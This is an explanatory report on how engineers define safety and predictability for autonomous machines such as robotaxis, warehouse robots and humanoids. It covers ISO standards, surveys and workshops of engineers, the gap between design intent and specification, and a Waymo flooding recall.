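# Engineers' views on the safety of autonomous machines, and why deployed machines depart from their design

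## What do engineers mean when they call an autonomous machine safe or predictable?

An autonomous machine senses its surroundings and chooses actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis, warehouse robots and inspection drones are examples. The idea is older than current AI. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway in London, an automated line with a good safety record. Its setting helps a great deal, because barriers keep people off the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. Newer machines work on open roads and beside people on factory floors, where much less is controlled.

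Most robots in use are still the older, single-purpose industrial kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, put their number at around 5 million. Humanoids, robots with roughly human bodies, are far fewer. About 2,500 shipped in 2024, and around 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026.

Engineers who build and assess autonomous machines use "safe" in a narrower sense than the everyday one, and "predictable" in several senses that are easy to confuse. Understanding what happens inside the machine makes both words easier to define.

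### Sensing, understanding, deciding, acting

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as a loop of four steps. First, the machine senses something. For example, a drone's barometer measures air pressure. Second, the machine derives a more abstract fact from the measurement, such as the drone's altitude, correcting for air temperature and weather. The measured and derived facts together form a world model, a continually updated representation of the machine's situation. Third, the machine uses this model to decide on a course of action, and fourth, it acts. The action changes the surroundings or the machine's position, the sensors register the change, and the loop starts again.

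Errors in this chain carry over from one step to the next. If a robotaxi's software labels a cyclist as a signpost, it may then choose a reasonable way to drive past a signpost. McDermid and colleagues therefore recommend two separate analyses, one to find errors that could enter the world model and another to find decisions that would be bad even if the world model were perfect.

Engineers can build the middle steps in two ways. They can write rules, such as "if an object is closer than two metres, stop", which another engineer can check line by line. Or they can use a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data. To make a pedestrian detector, for example, they collect many example images and adjust the component until its answers match them, without writing a definition of a pedestrian. The component then has to give answers about scenes that were not among its examples,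 and the code contains no rule for what it should do there.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of academics and practitioners, treats the choice between rules and learned components as a compromise. Rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned components usually cope better as the task grows. In one case study, DAISY, a hospital triage assistant, applies rules that clinicians specified, so staff can examine how it reached a suggestion. In another, an underwater vehicle that follows pipes uses neural networks to interpret its sonar. Many machines combine the two, applying decision rules that people wrote to the output of learned perception.

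### Hazard, risk and an acceptable level of danger

The most careful definitions come from the car industry, in ISO 21448, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's behaviour, such as braking hard on a motorway for no reason. Such braking leads to harm only if another car is close behind and its driver reacts too late. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

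To engineers, safety means the absence of *unreasonable* risk. ISO defines a risk as unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context, so the technical definition depends on a moral judgement that measurement cannot supply. Ordinary usage is stricter. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) quotes a dictionary that defines being safe as not being in danger or at risk at all. The review warns that rules based on this absolute definition could leave developers in legal doubt or keep the technology off the road. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, states that some risk always remains in systems this complex.

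Some people in the field are also dissatisfied with the technical definition. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that an acceptable vehicle must do more than cause less total harm than human drivers. A fleet could reduce total harm while shifting danger from one group of people to another, or driving in ways that would count as negligent in a person.

Two further terms tie any claim of safety to a place and a use. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions, such as location, weather and speed, in which the designers intend the machine to work. ISO also includes the state of the machine itself, such as its sensing capabilities. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. McDermid and colleagues show why the environment matters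 with the example of a humanoid that assists residents of a retirement home. It may be physically identical to one in a factory, but the hazards and precautions differ. A safety case for the factory therefore does not show that the machine is safe in the home.

### Harm from a fault, and harm without one

Functional safety deals with dangerous malfunctions, such as a short circuit that disables a car's electronic brake controller. ISO's standard for it, ISO 26262, covers unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. The usual remedies are good engineering practice, spare components, and a fallback that brings the vehicle to a safe state.

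Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that engineers grade such hazards by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is exposed to the situation, and how controllable the event is. Controllability means the chance that the driver reacts in time, but a driverless vehicle has no driver. Shinde and colleagues propose measuring instead how reliably the vehicle can hand over to its own backup system before the hazard turns into a crash. They also warn that a backup included in the design may not be available when the vehicle needs it. For example, the vehicle can't pull over onto the shoulder if the shoulder is blocked.

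Suppose a car is travelling on a highway when its automatic emergency braking software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. Nothing in the car is broken, and the program runs exactly as its programmers wrote it. ISO gives this as an example of a problem in the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of its standard ISO 21448.

ISO traces such hazards to two kinds of weakness that contribute to dangerous behaviour. A specification insufficiency is an error or omission in the specification. For example, the designers of a cruise control may not fully specify the following distance, so the car ends up too close to the one in front. Many such omissions stem from what *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and Lawton, 2019) calls the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend and what they write in the specification. A performance insufficiency is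 a limit on what a working component can do, such as a sensor's short range or an algorithm's tendency to confuse signs with cars. Either weakness can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, a particular circumstance in use, leads to dangerous behaviour. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever made that sign resemble a vehicle from that angle.

The two standards cover different problems. According to ISO, the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses faults that cause deviations from it. A manufacturer could therefore do flawless work on functional safety and still sell a car that brakes for road signs. ISO concedes that such weaknesses could also be called systematic faults, but it treats them separately because the countermeasures differ. A second brake controller helps when the first one fails, but a second copy of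 the same vision software would probably make the same mistake about the sign. ISO adds that its examples of problems without a fault, such as a failure to perceive the surroundings correctly, are particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

### Three senses of "predictable"

Somebody who asks for a predictable machine may want any of three things.

A machine is *predictable in each action* if engineers can say beforehand what it will do in a given situation. It is *predictable within limits* if they cannot foresee each action but can show that it never enters certain dangerous states while stated assumptions hold. It is *predictable on average* if they know, with a stated level of confidence, its rate of harm over many hours or miles.

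A safety guarantee depends on its assumptions. Farrell and colleagues describe a pattern common to many formal specifications, in which the system guarantees some properties on the assumption that others hold. Some of these assumptions are mundane. *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) notes that a guarantee about a controller depends on the timing of the computer that runs it. For example, a proof that an arm will stop before it touches a person may assume that each sensor reading arrives on schedule. If a reading comes late, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer applies to the arm.

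ISO's example of predictability on average is a target that engineers derive from traffic statistics, which allows no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. Working out how much driving it takes to show that a vehicle meets such a target is a hard statistical problem.

An industrial arm that welds the same seam all day inside a cage is predictable in all three senses, mostly because its designers removed nearly everything that could vary. It follows a fixed program, so an engineer can say where the tip will be at any second of the cycle. It is also predictable within limits, because the cage keeps people out of its reach as long as the gate interlock works and nobody climbs over. And with millions of industrial robots in service, engineers have plenty of experience from which to estimate how often they hurt someone.

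A robotaxi's makers, by contrast, cannot say beforehand what it will do at every junction, because that depends on what other people do and on how learned components interpret the scene. They can set some limits, such as a top speed or a boundary on the map. Guaranteeing that the car will never hit anyone is much harder, because the guarantee would have to assume that the car perceives its surroundings correctly and that other road users behave within certain bounds. They have the best chance of predicting how the cars will behave on average, because a fleet repeats the same kind of work over many miles and its operator can count the crashes.

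Household humanoids are the hardest machines to call safe or predictable. Nobody can list their actions in advance, because people give them loosely worded requests in rooms where the furniture gets moved. Limits are harder to set too, because the simplest precaution, cutting the power, can itself cause harm. In ZDNet Korea's Korean-language report *Making Safety Standards for Humanoids* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation trade association A3, explains that a robot that has to balance continuously can fall over when its power goes off, unlike a statically stable one. ISO is drafting a standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, with publication planned for about May 2028, but it covers industrial robots, not household ones. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that key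 safety standards lag behind the technology. General-purpose humanoids have not worked in homes for long enough, or in large enough numbers, to give a trustworthy average rate of harm.

The home is only part of what makes a general-purpose humanoid hard to predict. Much of the difficulty comes from its open-ended range of tasks and the learned components that let it attempt them. The case studies collected by Farrell and colleagues include a more predictable household robot, Care-O-bot, which was an assistant in a test house at the University of Hertfordshire. It selects its behaviours using high-level rules that people can read. Researchers verified properties of its decision-making by model checking, a technique in which software examines the possible states of a model of the system. This makes the robot somewhat predictable, although a proof about its decision rules does not show that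 the sensor data they rely on is correct.

### One sense without another

A predictable machine can still be unsafe. If the car from the earlier example brakes for the same sign every time, an engineer who knows about the sign can forecast the braking exactly, but the braking is still dangerous.

Two machines can also have the same average success rate but differ in how consistently they perform each task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and propose a way to measure consistency. An agent attempts each task many times, and $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. Its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall score is the average across tasks.

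For example, two household robots might each have ten chores. The first always manages nine of them and always fails at the tenth, say carrying glassware. The second succeeds 90% of the time at every chore. Both have a success rate of 90%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores $(0.8)^2 = 0.64$. The first robot's owner can carry the glassware himself, whereas the second's owner can't know in advance which chore will go wrong.

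The literature also uses "predictable" in two other ways. Shinde and colleagues call a vehicle predictable when pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate its next move in time to respond. This is close to predictability in each action, but it depends on what bystanders can tell from the street, so a car that its engineers understand well could still baffle a cyclist. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent predictable when its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so that the user knows when to check its work.

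### What 99% leaves over

Even a machine with a high success rate can make many mistakes if it acts often. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, so it makes 100 mistakes a day.

At 99.99% the same robot makes one mistake a day, or 365 a year, and a thousand such robots together make a thousand a day. One mistake per robot per year would require a success rate of about 99.99997%. These are averages and do not show when mistakes will happen. If each movement were independent of the others, the robot at 99.99% would make no mistakes on about 37% of days. In practice mistakes may well cluster, because one condition can spoil many movements in a row. For example, a hundred mistakes might all happen in the twenty minutes when low sunlight hits a glass table.

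The count also leaves out severity, which is half of the definition of risk. A machine that folds a hundred towels crookedly makes more mistakes than one that spills scalding water once on someone who cannot get out of the way, but it does less harm.

Weighting errors by severity helps, but only partly. Rabanser and colleagues give a minor violation a weight of 0.25 and a serious one a weight of 1, then multiply the frequency of violations by their average weight. A robot that makes 100 minor errors in 10,000 movements scores $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$. A robot that makes 25 serious errors in the same number of movements also scores $0.0025 \times 1 = 0.0025$, though few people would consider the two equally safe in a nursing home. Different weights would not remove the problem, because in any single total, enough small errors count as much as a large one. Partly for this reason, Rabanser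 and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint. They also cite an example from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration sets a separate target for the worst outcomes of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

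## What do engineers say when they are surveyed or interviewed?

Few studies have asked the people who build or assess autonomous machines what they think about safety. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports an anonymous online survey of developers about how they built and checked their systems and what gave them trouble. For their master's thesis, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026), Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed car-industry professionals about ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

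The other evidence comes from meetings. The report by Farrell and colleagues, the source of several earlier case studies, came out of the workshop Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems (ERAS). *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues) summarises a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Manchester where UK regulators set out the evidence they would want for an autonomous inspection robot. These three reports give the outcome of each group's discussion but not how many people held each view.

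| Study | Who took part | How many | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues | Developers and researchers, most often from the space industry | 110 | April to June 2019 |
| Troubitsyna and colleagues | Industrial engineers, academics and a few public officials | 38 listed | April 2024 |
| Farrell and colleagues | Almost all academics | 30 | June 2024 |
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | Six UK regulatory and assurance bodies, alongside industry and academic participants | 9 people named from the six bodies | September 2024 |
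| Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | Car-industry safety engineers, researchers and others | 18 | Published June 2026 |

### Confidence where the surroundings are controlled

The ERAS participants saw the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly limit the surroundings, the tasks and the contact with people. Robots there, like the caged welding arm, are predictable within limits. Farrell and colleagues add that most machines described as working in the real world are sheltered in some way. For example, a robot that maintains a solar farm works inside a fence. The developers of DAISY, the triage assistant, designed it with clinicians but have not yet evaluated it with real patients. The ERAS participants mostly regarded such restrictions as sensible engineering. They also asked whether AI should sometimes be kept out of the safety-critical parts of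 a system.

The Dagstuhl group, which included engineers from Waymo, Nvidia, Bosch and Siemens, came to a similar view. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, higher-level safety functions that use no AI could reduce the danger from an AI component's mistakes in a factory. The participants doubted that this solution would adapt easily to more open places. They also thought that the current lack of understanding limits learned components to functions whose failure is acceptable, and that engineers should learn from these low-stakes applications.

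Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues conclude more optimistically from their survey that industry had already successfully built safety-critical systems with substantial autonomy. Of the 97 people who answered the question, 45% worked on applications where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Between 50% and 67% of the components they described had full autonomy, depending on the task. In an earlier survey of the space sector, published in 2006, 45% of the systems only notified people automatically.

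These views conflict less than they seem to. In 2019 only 12% of the components used machine learning, while 35% followed explicit rules and many others relied on planning software or statistical filtering. About 40% of the respondents worked in the space industry, where machines face hard conditions but do not encounter pedestrians. None of the survey's research questions concerned accidents. "Success" here means that engineers built such systems, and nobody measured how safe they were.

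### Why behaviour is hard to foresee

The developers rated six possible difficulties for each autonomous component they had worked on. System complexity was a moderate or major difficulty for 67% of components, and uncertainty about the surroundings for 57%. Non-deterministic algorithms, which can give different results for the same input, caused difficulties for only 23%. Interaction between people and computers was the least common difficulty, at 9%.

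Regulators at the Manchester workshop were much more worried about how people and machines interact. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, participants from several sectors asked how much a person should supervise a robot. Participants also discussed what the operator's display must show and how operators lose track of a situation that a machine is handling. Part of the difference may come from the samples, since few people are near a spacecraft when it operates. It may also come from the jobs, because developers deal with complexity every day, while operators' problems with a machine may only appear once it is in use and has become the regulator's concern. The 9% figure is therefore weak evidence that interaction is a small problem.

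The Dagstuhl participants gave a more basic reason why engineers cannot foresee the behaviour of learned components. Safety engineers normally work from a fault model, a validated account of how a part works and how it fails. This account is based on physical laws for hardware and on logic for conventional software. Engineers use it to decide what to test. For example, if a metal bracket fails through fatigue, they load and unload it thousands of times. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that engineers have no comparable theory for learned components, so they have no clear guide to what to control in the data and training, or to which tests would justify confidence. This claim concerns the predictability of each action, and several people in the group work for employers that develop such components.

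The same group agreed that "unknown unknowns", hazards that nobody has thought of, are unavoidable for machines in the real world. It added that a lack of knowledge can make engineers overconfident. Farrell and colleagues go further, saying that nobody can guarantee absolute safety for a system that interacts with unpredictable surroundings. They therefore want laws that establish who is responsible and liable when something goes wrong.

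The car professionals seem resigned to some of this. In their first twelve interviews, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld identified the theme that black boxes (systems whose inner workings people cannot follow) are inevitable and that industry and society will have to accept them.

Opinion differs on how far mathematical proof can help. The Dagstuhl participants thought formal modelling of neural networks would probably never be feasible, because the networks have too many dimensions. They saw more promise in verifying the parts around the network, such as monitors that catch dangerous outputs, and they noted successful experiments with verifying decision-making and route planning. The ERAS participants also called for combining networks with parts that can be verified, but they were more optimistic about proof. Their report describes tools that already check properties of trained networks,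 though not yet in a way that carries over to a whole machine. It also sets a milestone of "fully-verified" systems that combine learned components with explicit reasoning. This optimism is not very surprising, since one of the two research communities that ERAS brought together specialises in formal proof. The group still expected certified systems of this kind to take more than twenty years.

### What would count as evidence

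The organisers of the Manchester workshop asked the regulators what evidence they expected in a safety case. The answers included simulation, physical tests, trials in restricted settings before wider use, and a systematic analysis of hazards. Regulators wanted developers to state their assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, which would let a regulator ask what happens when one of them fails. They also wanted developers to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and to provide tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI. Most of these requests concern predictability within limits.

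The regulators wanted proof that a human operator can step in when needed. The breakout groups discussed how a safety case for an autonomous robot should differ from one for a human-operated machine, and they asked for proof that the robot can handle failures unsupervised. Both demands are reasonable, and a developer may have to meet both, for instance with an underwater robot that loses its connection to the surface. Each demand needs its own evidence, because an operator's skill at intervening is not evidence of what the robot does alone. The group that considered railway inspection added that human-operated systems often cope better with unplanned events such as trespassers on the line.

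What developers reported doing in 2019 seems to fall short of these expectations. Only 24% of the systems in the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues had been certified. Of the 36 people who said which qualities they had checked, 83% had checked performance, 56% safety and 11% security. Of the 32 who answered a separate question, 56% had specifically tested or otherwise verified the autonomous functions, 22% had not, and the question did not apply to the rest. The comparison is rough because the regulators spoke five years later, about inspection robots in Britain. However, the survey respondents came mostly from space, aviation and the military, where one would expect more checking than elsewhere.

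Engineers at Dagstuhl also objected to the popular shortcut of measuring the safety of the learned component by itself. They argued that safety belongs to the whole system, so a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction in terms. One can measure the component's performance, but someone then has to work out what that performance means for the vehicle. Farrell and colleagues show why this is difficult with the example of a car that misreads a give-way sign. An accuracy score counts any misreading as one mistake, but a car that takes the sign for a stop sign will probably stop unnecessarily, while one that takes it for a 30 mph speed limit may drive straight into the junction.

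For whole vehicles, the Dagstuhl participants knew of no broadly accepted number that defines "safe enough". They thought a manufacturer would probably have to show more than a statistical average. They shared Koopman and Widen's concerns about shifted risk and negligent driving, and wanted to know whether the manufacturer had dealt with hazards it already knew about.

Troubitsyna and colleagues add that the uncertainty of a safety forecast matters as much as the forecast itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that engineers expect each of two fleets to have ten serious crashes a year. The plausible range is eight to twelve for the first fleet and one to sixty for the second. The expected harm is the same, but only the second fleet has a real chance of disaster, and its operator might do better to collect more data before launching.

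The sharpest disagreement in the seminar report is about removing the safety driver. Some companies count the miles they drive without a crash while a safety driver is on board, then use the result to justify further miles with nobody at the wheel. Some participants defended this because a company can't sell a driverless car without showing that it can drive without a driver. Others thought such demonstrations serve marketing, and that the safety driver should stay while engineers are still building confidence. The dispute is partly about who may be exposed to risk while the evidence is incomplete, so the two sides can accept the same crash statistics and still disagree.

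### Standards on paper and at work

Standards are meant to turn such opinions into routine practice, but the interviews by Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld suggest that this has barely begun for AI in cars. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for conforming to it. The first twelve interviewees had a median of 25 years in industry, and the six in a second round had a median of ten. Most of them were generally familiar with the subject but had no particular practical experience of it, so the interviewers gave a short presentation on the concepts. Their answers are therefore better evidence of their companies' current practice than of how well the specification works.

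Another theme from the interviews is that standards fit real development badly, which makes verification more of a burden and leads people to take shortcuts. The researchers' labels for passages in the transcripts include "safety doesn't equal compliance" and "lying about compliance". A label needs only one passage in one interview, so the second label shows that lying came up in at least one recorded interview, but not how common it is.

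The Dagstuhl participants similarly complained about people who treat a standard as a checklist, and about conflicts of interest between engineers and corporate voices on the committees that write standards. One of their examples is SAE J3016, which sorts driving automation into levels from none to full. Some people had used it to influence policy, assuming that risk rises with each level. The participants thought the risk was instead highest at the middle levels, where a car may do much of the driving but still need a person to take over.

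In their second round of interviews, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld asked about using AI tools to help with safety paperwork and testing. The participants, who have to argue that the AI in a car is safe, were all open to this in some form. They disagreed about how much to automate, but insisted on keeping a person in the process because a person has to be accountable. Many distrusted current AI because they considered it immature.

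### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who study AI in general have answered much bigger surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected forecasts in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date forecast in the 2022 edition, which had 738 respondents. The researchers also compared response rates across groups and found that most were similar, which is a better check on bias than any of the engineering studies offers.

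AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 edition. AI Impacts, which runs the survey series, describes its subject as when AI will reach human-level capabilities, how fast progress will be, and how good or bad the consequences may be. Those questions are very different from whether a particular robotaxi will stop for a child. A researcher could expect very capable AI soon and have no opinion on the robotaxi, or could think that greater capability will make perception safer and goals harder to control. The 13-year shift between two editions only a year apart is another reason to treat the pooled answers as a record of what researchers believed that autumn rather than a measurement of the technology.

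Two other recent studies cover risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to prioritize AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading AI companies about scenarios of explosive growth. This suggests that in engineering studies too, a workshop of academics and a workshop of company staff could describe the field differently, even if both were honest.

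### Who answered, and what nobody asked

Most of the engineering samples are smaller than they appear. Although 110 people qualified for the developer survey, only 38 gave details of any autonomous component, and 32 answered the question about bugs. The 28% who had seen bugs specific to autonomous functions were therefore about nine people. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 research-paper authors, so it is unclear which population the respondents represent. Only 9% worked in the car industry, compared with 33% in the team's earlier survey on a related subject. The team suspects that many car engineers are legally barred from discussing their work. If so, the survey missed many of the people who know most about the autonomous machines the public encounters.

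The workshops are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Koopman and Widen, who argued in print that an average is not enough, both attended the Dagstuhl seminar, and Koopman helped to organise it. The seminar's conclusion about averages is therefore not independent of their argument, though it may well have persuaded the other participants. Burton, an author of *Mind the Gaps*, was there too, and he chairs the ISO working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester took part in ERAS and helped write the report on the regulators' workshop. That report and the Dagstuhl one don't name who held which view, which probably made people franker but prevents readers from seeing who disagreed.

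Some of the work has a commercial partner. IBM supervised the thesis jointly with the university, and the engineering company Amentum is a partner in the research centre that hosted the regulators. These partnerships don't discredit the findings, but they can affect which questions researchers consider worth asking. Older surveys are of little help, because Georgia Tech's survey of roboticists dates from 2008 and the chip designer Arm paid for Forrester's survey of 54 practitioners.

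The questions limit what anyone can conclude about predictability. Abeywickrama and colleagues asked regulators what challenges they foresaw in assuring an autonomous robot, and the regulators listed challenges. The ERAS organisers asked what the future should look like and how to get there, which assumes that it can be reached. Neither question gave respondents an obvious place to say that they thought the whole project was hopeless.

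The ERAS and Dagstuhl groups agree that some danger will remain in open surroundings and that safety is much easier to argue for in controlled ones. The regulators and both groups want to combine several kinds of evidence because none of them trusts any single method alone. But no one asked the engineers in these studies whether a machine with learned components, working among the public, can be made predictable within limits, or how confident they are in their answer. They also weren't asked what rate of serious harm they would accept from such a machine, or what evidence would change their minds. So no survey supports the claim that most engineers believe safe autonomy is possible, or the opposite claim.

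Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are now repeating their survey. The new answers should show whether system complexity is still the top difficulty for developers, or whether learned components, which have become more common since 2019, now cause them more difficulty.

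## Why can designers not write down everything they intend?

Before anyone can build or test an autonomous machine, its designers have to turn what they want into a specification, a written account of what the machine must do. What they want is usually vague. A robotaxi company wants cars that take people across town without hurting anyone or holding up traffic. Its engineers could all agree on that goal and still disagree about what a car should do at a flooded underpass. The specification has to be much more explicit, because programmers and testers work from it.

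Burton and colleagues call the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the semantic gap. They describe the intentions as implicit, ambiguous and more varied than the specification, so part of the gap would remain even if nobody had been careless. Ordinary engineering projects have a milder form of this problem, which engineers handle by collecting and reviewing requirements systematically and by running field tests on a representative range of uses. Burton and colleagues think the problem is far harder to handle when the surroundings are unpredictable and the machine makes decisions that a person used to make.

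The gap between what designers intend and what they write down matters most for predictability within limits. To prove that a machine never enters a dangerous state, engineers must first describe that state, so the proof doesn't cover dangers they left out.

### Three causes of the gap

Burton and colleagues trace the gap to the surroundings, to the machine itself, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the machine.

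Burton and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to write a complete specification of the surroundings for city driving. They call city streets an open context, meaning that nobody can fully describe them in advance. People and vehicles of many shapes and speeds use the streets, and new kinds of transport keep appearing. People may also change how they walk and drive in response to driverless cars. Even a specification that was complete at launch would therefore go out of date.

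The machine's own complexity also makes the specification harder to write. City driving requires several kinds of sensor, such as cameras and radar, because each kind has weaknesses. Software has to reconcile their readings, predict what other people will do and choose an action. The specification has to allow for the limits of all these parts. For example, it should settle what the car does when the radar detects an object that the camera doesn't. Some systems also keep learning in use, so they can behave in ways that nobody considered when writing the specification.

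The transfer of decisions from the driver to the car is easier to overlook. When a person drives, the car's specification can leave out a great deal because the driver supplies the missing judgement. Burton and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that a driver can pass only by crossing a solid line. Most drivers cross the line. A car that always obeys it may block traffic or get hit from behind, but a programmer cannot implement "cross solid lines when sensible". Without a driver, the specification has to determine what the car does in every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

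Burton and colleagues don't think the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whom to kill, is a useful model of this difficulty. Manufacturers try to avoid such dilemmas through cautious driving, and they can't imagine in advance all the details that would affect the right choice. In practice, more mundane judgements cause trouble. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, announced a recall concerning junctions where a person directs traffic. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the recall followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. "Follow the officer's directions" is a reasonable requirement, but it doesn't specify how long a direction stays valid once the car can no longer see the officer.

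Designers can narrow the semantic gap, but the measures have drawbacks. They can surround a learned component with other sensors and plausibility checks so that less depends on it, which adds parts and raises the cost. They can also restrict a car to a mapped part of a city, keep a driver on board to supervise, or have the car stop at the roadside when a situation is unclear. A car that drives only on dry, mapped streets has a smaller gap mainly because its designers have excluded wet and unmapped ones. Burton and colleagues point out that such restrictions reduce what the machine can do, though they expect engineers to relax them as evidence accumulates.

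### Why learning from examples does not remove the gap

Machine learning looks like a way around all this, since engineers can train a pedestrian detector on examples without ever defining a pedestrian.

Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the problem to a later stage. Engineers no longer have to write out the intended behaviour, but they have to show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a video detector gives an object an 83% chance of being a pedestrian in one frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives the same object a 26% chance of being human and a 67% chance of being a road sign. It is hard to work out why the result changed. An engineer could at least have compared a written rule with the intention before the car went on the road.

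Testers also need a description of correct behaviour to test against, and engineers turned to machine learning because they lacked one. Learning still helps, because people can usually tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian even though they can't define one. Engineers can therefore use many separate judgements in place of a written definition. But those judgements only cover the pictures somebody looked at, and what the machine meets in use may differ from them, which is called distribution shift.

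Between December 2021 and April 2022, researchers held seven group interviews with 19 practitioners who worked on driving automation at five companies. The interviews were about perception systems, which interpret what the sensors detect. The practitioners said they found it hard to break a specification down for the learned components.

Conventional engineering routinely breaks requirements down into more detailed ones. A requirement that a car stop within a certain distance becomes a requirement on the brakes, then one on the brake pads, and physics connects each level to the next. For a perception system, the requirements start with the car's behaviour, then cover the model's accuracy, the training data, and finally the annotations, which are the labels people attach to the data. The researchers found it difficult to connect these levels directly. Suppose a car must not hit people on crutches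 at dusk. Nobody can calculate from this how many pictures of people on crutches the training data needs, or how exactly an annotator must draw the outline of a crutch.

The practitioners had trouble specifying data and annotations, describing rare situations, and quantifying quality requirements. They also found it hard to make a car detect whether it is still inside its operational design domain. This undermines one of the standard ways of narrowing the gap, since a limit on where the car may drive is only useful if a system detects when the car has left it. To cope, practitioners described requirements partly through scenarios and simulations, but they struggled to make the scenarios realistic.

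These findings come from a small sample. The researchers recruited interviewees through open calls to the Swedish car industry, their own contacts and suggestions from other interviewees. Few new topics came up after the first five interviews, which suggests that the list of difficulties is fairly complete for people like these. The interviews don't measure how often each difficulty leads to a dangerous car.

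### What the flooded-road recall shows

ISO distinguishes between a specification insufficiency, which is a flaw in what designers wrote, and a performance insufficiency, which is a limit of a working part. This distinction helps in examining a real case where a triggering condition exposed such a weakness.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to the defect report that Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that the flood washed the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio. Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in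 the city earlier that month.

Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which was in software they share. It wrote one sentence describing the defect, saying that on higher-speed roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that was potentially impassable. It left the field for the cause blank, so outsiders have to infer both the intention and the rule from what the car did.

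The designers presumably intended the car to drive through water it could cross safely and stay out of water it couldn't. They presumably also didn't want it to stop for every puddle, because on a 40 mph road the cars behind might run into it. The rule, whether programmers wrote it or the software learned it, was in effect to slow down and continue. That works for shallow water but doesn't cover water too deep to cross at any speed.

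Since the car detected the water, the recall looks like a plain specification insufficiency, with no effective requirement to stop. But Waymo's description includes the word "potentially", which leaves room for a more complicated explanation. The car may have judged depth poorly, and the designers may have chosen a response that suits most of the water a car meets. In that case a performance insufficiency (the poor judgement of depth) combined with a specification insufficiency (no safe response to water of uncertain depth). Correcting either one might have been enough. With better judgement of depth, the car would seldom be in doubt, so a lenient rule for uncertain cases would rarely matter. If the car instead always stopped when in doubt, it would avoid deep water despite its poor judgement, though the unnecessary stops would annoy people. The triggering condition was deep water on a fast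 road, so the weakness could remain hidden for as long as the cars met only puddles there.

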